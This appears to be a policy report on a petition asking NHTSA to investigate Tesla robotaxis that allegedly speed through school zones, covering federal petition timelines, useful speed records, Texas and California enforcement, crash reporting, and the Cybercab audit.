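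A new petition in June 2023 asked NHTSA to reconsider. The petitioner attributed some or all of the incidents to heavy demands on the cars' 12-volt electrical systems (NHTSA, 2023). NHTSA rejected the petition on 4 December 2026, after considering further material from the petitioner and information from Tesla (Lee-Jones, *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*, 2026). The agency again thought driver error was the likely cause (Claims Journal, *Recall of 2.2 Million Tesla Vehicles Over Acceleration Claims Rejected*, 2026).

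The first petition failed despite citing more than 200 complaints, because the crash data NHTSA obtained pointed to driver error. The school-zone petitioner has only three videos, but the same kind of data could confirm what they show. Tesla also couldn't blame a driver for the speed of an unsupervised robotaxi.

### A denial despite a recognised risk

The school-zone file looks more like a petition NHTSA received on 24 November 2025 about emergency door releases. The petitioner argued that the mechanical release in the 2022 Model 3, which opens a front door when the power fails, was hard to find. NHTSA (2026) found one matching complaint for about 179,000 cars, and it concerned the petitioner's own car, which had lost power in a crash.

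NHTSA denied the petition on 22 July 2026, although it accepted that a hidden release could trap people in a burning car and lead to severe injury or death. It didn't think the petition pointed to a likely defect that would justify an investigation, and the safety standard the petitioner cited sets no requirements for the release's location or labelling.

NHTSA had also received a petition for a new standard requiring an obvious way out of every vehicle. It granted that one and cited the planned rule as a reason for denying the other petition. The grant commits the agency to begin work on a rule, but not to issue one. Any change could take years, according to *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* (Kovac, 2026).

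NHTSA could treat school zones the same way, by denying the petition and proposing a rule on how automated cars must respond to speed limits. A rule would cover every robotaxi company, but it would do nothing in the meantime about a fault in Tesla's current software.

The door file also makes the count of incidents in the school-zone file less certain. The single complaint in the door file had a different ODI number from the petition, so the one report in the ODI column of the school-zone file may also be separate from the petition. It could still be about the same events as the videos.

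### Challenging a denial

If NHTSA denies a petition, it must publish its reasons in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Its rules allow it 45 days to do so.

The petitioner probably can't overturn a denial in court. Section 30162 doesn't provide for court review, and in *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1988) the D.C. Circuit held that judges could not review NHTSA's refusal to investigate an alleged defect, because the law contained no standard for judging that choice. A petitioner might still be able to ask a court to make NHTSA issue an overdue decision, but NHTSA could then deny the petition.

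Filing again with better evidence is more practical. A month of recordings showing robotaxis passing the same school every morning, with the beacon in view, would support a much stronger petition than three clips from social media.

### The January deadline

NHTSA has 120 days from the day it receives a petition to grant or deny it. The school-zone petition arrived on 23 September 2026, so the deadline is 21 January 2027. If NHTSA denied the petition that day, it would have until 7 March to publish its reasons.

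NHTSA often misses this deadline by months or years. In another *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021), it rejected a request about Tesla's battery software more than two years after receiving it. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Closes Defect Petition Covering 2 Million Tesla Vehicles* (2026) dates the wrong-pedal petition to March 2023, and NHTSA closed it three years later (NHTSA, 2026). The slowest case found, described in PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Declines Probe Into Runaway Throttle Claims*, was about throttles in Kia and Hyundai cars.

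| Subject of the petition | Filed or received | Denied | Time taken | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla battery software | 17 September 2019 | 5 October 2021 (published) | 749 days | NHTSA |
| Sudden acceleration in Teslas | 19 December 2019 | 13 January 2021 (published) | 391 days | NHTSA |
| Kia and Hyundai throttles | 10 October 2021 | 18 June 2026 (published) | About 4 years 8 months | PolicyRisk |
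| Wrong-pedal errors in Teslas | March 2023 | 18 March 2026 | About 3 years | NHTSA |
| Sudden acceleration in Teslas, second petition | June 2023 | 4 December 2026 | About 3 years 5 months | Lee-Jones |
| Tesla door releases | 24 November 2025 | 22 July 2026 | 240 days | NHTSA |

Even the fastest of these decisions took twice the legal limit of 120 days. Three of the dates are when NHTSA published its reasons, which it has 45 days to do, but subtracting those 45 days would still leave all three decisions over the limit. These six petitions are not a random sample, and others may have been decided faster, but they suggest that a decision is more likely after 21 January than before it.

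If NHTSA misses the deadline, the petition stays open and does not succeed automatically. Section 30162 sets no penalty for a late decision.

The agency started quickly, opening the robotaxi file 16 days after the petition arrived. It took 108 days to open a file on the brakes of the 2010 Ford Fusion Hybrid, judging by the receipt date in *Service Brakes, Hydraulic*, a page on a car-complaints site, and the opening date in NHTSA (2026). But it opened the first sudden-acceleration file after only 25 days and then took another year to finish it.

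There appears to be no reliable count of how many defect petitions NHTSA grants. It denied all six in the table, as well as a 2025 petition about plastic shields under the Ford Explorer, according to its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition, DP25-001*. These seven denials don't establish a grant rate, because denials are easier to find than grants. NHTSA must publish its reasons for every denial, but a grant may appear only as a new investigation.

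### What happens after a grant

If NHTSA grants the petition, ODI must promptly open an investigation. The investigation usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which investigators gather reports and send the manufacturer questions, as they did with Waymo over school buses.

NHTSA can close a case at this stage even if the reported behaviour is real. In July 2026 it closed an evaluation it had opened in 2022 into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, partly because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). It could also close the robotaxi case if the cars are found to exceed school-zone speed limits by only one or two miles an hour.

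If the concern remains, the investigators begin an engineering analysis, a more detailed technical study. In March 2026 NHTSA did this with an investigation it had opened in 2024 into Full Self-Driving in reduced visibility. NHTSA (2026) planned to study how well Tesla's updated software detects that visibility has worsened, how it warns the driver and which cars can receive the update. It also planned to examine six more incidents. For school zones, an engineering analysis might involve driving robotaxis with different software versions past beacons and measuring when they slow down.

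A manufacturer can file a recall at any point and often does before NHTSA orders one. Waymo filed its school bus recall 54 days after NHTSA opened its evaluation. If a company refuses, NHTSA can issue an initial decision that a defect exists, hear from the company and the public, and then make a final decision and order a recall. In April 2026, it issued an initial decision against a Chinese manufacturer of air bag inflators, the devices that fill the bag in a crash (*Initial Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators*, 2026). A company that still disagrees can fight the order in court, as GM did in the 1970s.

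A petition about older Jeeps went through most of these stages. In October 2009 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, asked NHTSA to investigate Grand Cherokees whose fuel tanks sat behind the rear axle, where a rear collision could rupture them and start a fire. NHTSA granted the petition in August 2010 and opened a preliminary evaluation. It began an engineering analysis in June 2012 and asked Chrysler for a recall a year later. Chrysler refused at first, then agreed to recall about 1.56 million vehicles, almost four years after the petition.

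Tesla could update its robotaxi software many times before an investigation ended, so investigators would need to record which version each car was running when it sped.

### The records that would test the allegation

NHTSA can ask Tesla for data before it decides on the petition, as it did in both sudden-acceleration reviews. The most useful records would be the robotaxis' speed logs. In the first of those reviews, the Model 3's log recorded speed once a second, in steps of 0.05 mph. A log like that would contain about 26 readings from a car crossing a quarter-mile school zone at 35 mph, enough to distinguish a car that braked late from one that never slowed down.

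The event data recorder, the "black box" that investigators often use after crashes, would be much less useful. On the Teslas NHTSA studied, it saved data only when an impact deployed the air bags or nearly did. A robotaxi that sped past a school without hitting anything would leave no such record.

Investigators would have to match the time and place of each speed reading with the zone's boundaries and hours. A city may have a record of when it programmed a beacon to flash, but footage from the car would be better evidence that the beacon worked that morning. Other records could help explain the speeding:

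| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Speed and location on every pass through an active school zone | How often the cars speed, by how much and at which schools |
| The limit the software used, and where it got it | Whether the car missed the reduced limit or exceeded a limit it had detected |
| Software version and speed settings for each trip | Whether an update caused or fixed the problem |
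| Map data, with the dates of any changes | Whether a zone was missing or had the wrong hours |
| Records of remote operators and safety monitors | Whether a person was controlling the car or had told it to proceed |
| Original footage from the filmed trips | Whether the sign was visible and the beacon was flashing |

The petition would not cover a clip of a speeding car if the records of human control showed that a Tesla employee was steering the car remotely at the time, though the clip might reveal a different problem.

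NHTSA would learn most from data on every pass through an active school zone. Suppose the cars made 10,000 passes in a month and were more than 5 mph over the limit on 400 of them. If 380 of those were at two schools, the most likely cause would be bad map data or a hidden sign there. If the 400 were spread evenly across all the schools, investigators would look at how the software handles school zones in general.

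A random sample would be enough if the full logs were too large to review. If NHTSA checked 300 passes through school zones and found no speeding, the true rate of speeding would probably be below 1 per cent. Tesla should not choose the sample, because it could favour trips on which the cars behaved well.

The agency would also need to check the data. In the first sudden-acceleration review, it had no crash data for 99 of the 217 crashes, and for 80 of those the data was not available. Tesla operates the robotaxis itself, so it should be able to supply more, provided it hasn't deleted the logs from September. NHTSA could check those logs against the three videos. If a video shows a robotaxi passing a school at 35 mph and Tesla's log for the same moment shows 20 mph, NHTSA would have to find out which was wrong before relying on the rest of the logs.

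## What state and federal authorities can see and do in the meantime

NHTSA may take months or years to decide the petition, and the robotaxis will keep driving past schools in the meantime. Texas authorities can act sooner. Police can cite a driverless car for speeding, and the state can suspend a robotaxi company's permission to operate. But police have rarely cited driverless cars so far, and the state's standard for a suspension is high.

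### Who answers for a speeding robotaxi in Texas

A speeding ticket normally goes to the human driver. For cars without one, a 2025 Texas law, *S.B. No. 2807*, makes the automated driving system (ADS) the legal operator while it is driving. This includes judging whether the car obeyed traffic law, where the ADS counts as the operator. The citation goes to the company that holds the state's authorisation to run the cars, which for a Tesla robotaxi is Tesla.

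The state's information sheet for police, TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), defines the operator differently from the statute, as whoever causes the automated driving system to engage. The statute would prevail in a dispute, but an officer would identify Tesla as the operator under either definition.

Private cars are treated differently. With Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the human driver still gets the ticket. If a car isn't operating under a state authorisation, the citation goes to its owner, and personal use requires no authorisation. Someone who buys a Cybercab could therefore get a ticket if it speeds past a school, even though the car has no brake pedal.

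### Citations and complaints in Austin

Austin police had issued six citations to driverless cars for moving violations by June 2026, according to Axios' *Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles* (2026). Lt. William White told the city council in April that ticketing a human driver takes a few minutes. To cite a driverless car, police have to describe the violation in a sworn affidavit and submit it to the municipal court. The television station KXAN counted fewer than a dozen citations in three years, despite hundreds of complaints, according to Guessing Headlights' *Austin Struggles to Hold Driverless Cars Accountable for Traffic Violations*.

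Tesla may not have received any of them. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, a blog post from a seller of Tesla accessories, attributes to White the statement that Tesla's robotaxis had received no traffic citations in Austin. The post is second-hand and predates the Cybercab service, but there appears to be no later report of a Tesla robotaxi being cited for speeding in Austin.

Tesla's robotaxis could have a clean record and still speed in school zones, because Texas bars cities from using cameras to enforce speed limits. An officer has to be near the school and measure the car's speed as it passes. Tesla also had very few cars for officers to observe. When the state's new rules took effect on 28 May, Tesla listed 42 robotaxis in Texas and Waymo listed 577, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026).

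Police and parking officers have cited driverless cars more often when evidence is easier to collect. Austin issues parking tickets to the vehicle regardless of who was driving, and Waymo had received 83 of them by mid-July, worth $9,325, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026). The school district's police issued Waymo another 25 tickets over school buses, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported, and the company paid them all. A parked car stays in place and many school buses carry cameras, but speeding is harder to document because a car doing 35 mph crosses a quarter-mile school zone in under half a minute.

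Austin also publishes an online dashboard of autonomous vehicle incidents, which staff update weekly with reports from other city departments and calls to the 3-1-1 service line, according to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles*. It held 230 entries by March 2026, including collisions, near misses and cars that ignored police directions. Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024) describes a resident's complaint to the city about a Waymo speeding near pedestrians during a music festival. It is unclear whether the dashboard contains a similar complaint about a Tesla.

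A single citation from an officer who had measured a Tesla's speed while a school-zone beacon was flashing would be better evidence than most video clips, because the officer would swear to the place, time and speed in an affidavit.

### When Texas can suspend a robotaxi service

Since 28 May 2026, a company has needed an authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) to carry passengers or goods without a human driver. The applicant must state that each vehicle:

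- can comply with Texas traffic law
- has a recording device
- has an ADS that complies with federal law, including the federal safety standards
- can bring itself to a safe stop if the ADS fails
- has a valid registration, title and insurance

The company must also give the state's Department of Public Safety a plan explaining how emergency crews should deal with the cars. TxDMV has to approve any complete application. The law doesn't include a driving test, so a company can start a service before any state official has seen its cars slow down for a school. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* says that an authorisation costs nothing and doesn't expire.

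The recording device may not help much in detecting speeding. TxDMV's sheet for police describes it as a way to retrieve information after a collision or traffic incident. If an ordinary event data recorder meets the requirement, speeding that doesn't lead to a crash would go unrecorded.

TxDMV can suspend an authorisation immediately if the company fails to keep its paperwork up to date. A company normally has five days to answer a request for updated information, according to a letter from the Office of the Texas Governor about the rules. Suspending a company over dangerous driving takes longer. TxDMV must first determine that a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and that operating it endangers the public, meaning it has caused or is likely to cause serious bodily injury. Texas defines serious bodily injury as an injury that causes death or a substantial risk of death, serious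 permanent disfigurement, or the lasting loss or impairment of a bodily function.

School-zone speeding without a crash fits this test poorly. A child hit at 33 mph could easily be injured that seriously, but on almost every pass there is no child in the road, so any single pass is unlikely to injure anyone. TxDMV could reply that it should consider all the passes a car will make, or all the cars that share its software. Its sheet for police also uses a looser test, whether the driving "could result" in serious injury, and a car doing 35 mph past a school at arrival time would meet that test. But the statute uses the word "likely", and TxDMV says it is unlikely to act in cases that fall short of the standard.

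Even in a strong case, the company gets time to fix the problem first. Suppose TxDMV sends Tesla a notice and allows it 30 days:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | TxDMV sends a notice with its evidence and the penalty it intends to impose |
| 30 | Tesla has not certified a fix, so TxDMV issues a decision to suspend |
| 40 | Last day for Tesla to ask TxDMV to review the decision |
| 50 | Last day for TxDMV to rule on the review; a suspension it upholds takes effect when it rules |
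| 60 | Last day for Tesla to request a hearing, if TxDMV ruled on day 50 |
| 110 | Last day for the hearing; if nobody holds one, Tesla automatically gets its authorisation back |

Tesla could stop the process before the deadline by correcting the fault, certifying that it had done so and explaining how. For a software fault, that might take only an update. The law doesn't require TxDMV to test the correction, though, and the correction may not work. Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the company had installed a fix. If Tesla's fix also failed, TxDMV would have to send another notice.

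Anyone can submit a complaint to TxDMV online, so the school-zone petitioner could send the same three videos there. TxDMV appears not to have announced any action against Tesla over speeding. State law bars cities from regulating automated vehicles, so Austin can't, for example, keep robotaxis off certain streets while children are arriving at school.

### California's notices and the freeway order

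Until July 2026, California police could do even less about a driverless car's moving violations than police in Texas. California's traffic law applied to human drivers, so officers could ticket a driverless car only for parking violations, according to AutoSpies, a car news site. In September 2025, an officer in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but could not ticket it.

A state law known as AB 1777 closed that gap on 1 July 2026. Police can now send the manufacturer a "notice of noncompliance", often called a ticket in news reports, for a moving violation, and the manufacturer must report it to the state, as Fox LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* explains. The reporting duty may matter more to a company than a fine would, because California's Department of Motor Vehicles also issues the permits that driverless cars need. A series of notices from one school would reach an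 agency that can restrict the service. In Texas, the 2025 law doesn't require anyone to forward a citation to TxDMV.

The notices would not currently help with Tesla because its Bay Area cars have human drivers, whom police can ticket for speeding past a school.

California has also restricted a service before anyone was hurt. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

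Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June over similar behaviour at closed ramps, so California was not relying on the federal recall to solve the problem. California restricted the cars only on the kind of road where the problem had occurred. An equivalent order for school zones would keep a company's cars off those streets during school hours. TxDMV can impose such a restriction, but only after giving the company notice and time to correct the fault.

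### What companies must report to NHTSA

NHTSA requires companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report certain crashes. The current rules appear to be those in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and expires three years after it was issued that April. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026), the agency asked for approval to keep collecting the reports for another three years.

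A company has to report only crashes, and a crash requires a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, injury or property damage. The ADS must have been in use at some point in the 30 seconds before the impact or during the crash. The robotaxi doesn't have to touch anything itself if its driving allegedly contributed to another vehicle's collision. Applied to a robotaxi speeding past a school, the rules work like this:

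| What happens | Must Tesla report it? | Deadline after Tesla learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| The car hits nothing | No | None |
| A child jumps out of the way, unhurt | No | None |
| The car clips a parked car and does $300 of damage | Yes | 15th of the next month |
| Another driver swerves to avoid it and does $3,000 of damage to a fence | Yes, if the robotaxi allegedly contributed | 15th of the next month |
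| The car hits a child, who is bruised | Yes | Five days |

All four reports in the school-zone file fall in the top row, because NHTSA recorded no crashes. The order doesn't require Tesla to report its cars speeding past schools, however often it happens, unless there is a crash. NHTSA can still act on incidents that aren't crashes, and it states in the order that it will consider them, but it has to learn about them some other way, such as from a petition or a video.

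The agency can put pressure on companies without a defect investigation. In July 2026 it gave developers until the end of the month to present solutions for driverless cars that were entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances (Popa, 2026, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*). It could make a similar demand about school zones, but that alone would not produce any speed data.

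Companies don't have to report how many cars they run or how far those cars travel, so the crash reports alone can't give a crash rate. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also warns that a company with better data from its cars may report more crashes simply because it learns of more.

Reports can also be late or incomplete. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) began an audit because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Tesla first reported a July 2025 robotaxi crash as property damage only, then revised the report in December to include minor injuries and a hospitalisation, according to AutoGuide's *Tesla's Robotaxis Have Had 14 Crashes In Less Than a Year*.

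### The Cybercab audit

NHTSA can demand much more than crash reports, as its audit of the Cybercab shows. That audit is about whether the car meets federal vehicle standards, not about speeding.

A week after opening the audit on 3 September 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order, a legal demand for answers under oath. According to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026), the order contained 21 requests, and Tesla faced penalties of up to $139 million if it did not answer fully and truthfully. NHTSA asked which standards Tesla believes do not apply to a car without a driver. It also asked about a braking standard that requires a foot control, which the Cybercab doesn't have.

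Tesla originally had until 30 September to reply. It asked for eight more weeks and got 30 days, which moved the deadline to 30 October. Tesla responded, but the public version contained one sentence, "The entirety of this file is confidential business information," according to Rivers's 6 November article, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (2026). NHTSA had announced no finding of a violation by late October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026), and appears not to have announced one since.

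NHTSA could use the same legal power to order Tesla to answer questions under oath about school zones, including questions about the speed records discussed earlier. It appears not to have done so. The agency sent the Cybercab order within a week of the audit's opening, so it can act quickly.

The audit could still affect how many robotaxis pass schools. If NHTSA decided that the Cybercab did not meet the standards, Tesla might have to recall the cars or stop adding them to the service. Texas might also question the car's authorisation, which requires compliance with federal law, among other conditions. Neither step would fix a fault in the software, and the Model Y robotaxis could keep running with it. NHTSA is rewriting several of the standards, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, which may make it easier to certify cars like the Cybercab.

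### Should the data be public?

Tesla claimed confidentiality in its one-sentence response, as it had for its 2025 answers about the robotaxi service. Under NHTSA's procedures, the agency keeps the material confidential until its chief counsel decides whether the claim is valid.

Tesla has a reasonable case for withholding some of this information from the public. Answers about how the company certified a car without pedals may describe engineering that rivals would like to copy. Releasing detailed trip records would also raise a privacy problem, because a log of rides that end at a school each morning could identify a family. Companies may be more open with a regulator if they expect it to keep their answers private, although this argument is weaker when an order requires sworn answers and carries large penalties.

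Publishing raw counts can mislead people too. If Tesla reported 400 cases of speeding in school zones and another company reported 40, Tesla would look worse even if its cars had driven through school zones 20 times as often. A company that recorded every minor case of speeding would also look worse than one that kept poor records.

The case for disclosure rests on the risk to people who have not agreed to take part in Tesla's service, such as a child crossing the road. The child's parents can't judge the danger if they can't read the file. Outside researchers can also catch mistakes that a company and a busy regulator miss. In a January 2026 survey of 2,228 American adults by the nonprofit Consumer Reports (2026), 89 per cent said companies should have to report to regulators collisions and other incidents that jeopardise safety. This shows support for reporting to the government, but not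 necessarily for publishing everything.

Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection as trade secrets, but it objects that companies can redact crash narratives, the written accounts of what happened, in their reports to NHTSA. It argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. NHTSA also limits confidentiality, letting companies claim it for only three items on the report form: the software version, whether the car was within its approved operating conditions, and the narrative. It tells companies to keep those claims narrow, which makes a claim over an entire file look excessive, even though the Cybercab order required far more technical information than a crash report does.

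Tesla's experience suggests that secrecy can work against it. According to Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, the company shared unredacted reports on 17 robotaxi incidents in May 2026. Most involved low speeds, and in several someone else hit a stationary Tesla. Those details made the company look better than a bare count of crashes had, and releasing them evidently did not reveal an important trade secret.

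Tesla could avoid most of the objections to publishing speed data by reporting, for each city, how many times its robotaxis drove through active school zones and how many of those times they exceeded the limit by more than 5 mph. These totals would not reveal its code or its passengers' trips. They might embarrass the company, but that is a poor reason to call a safety record confidential.
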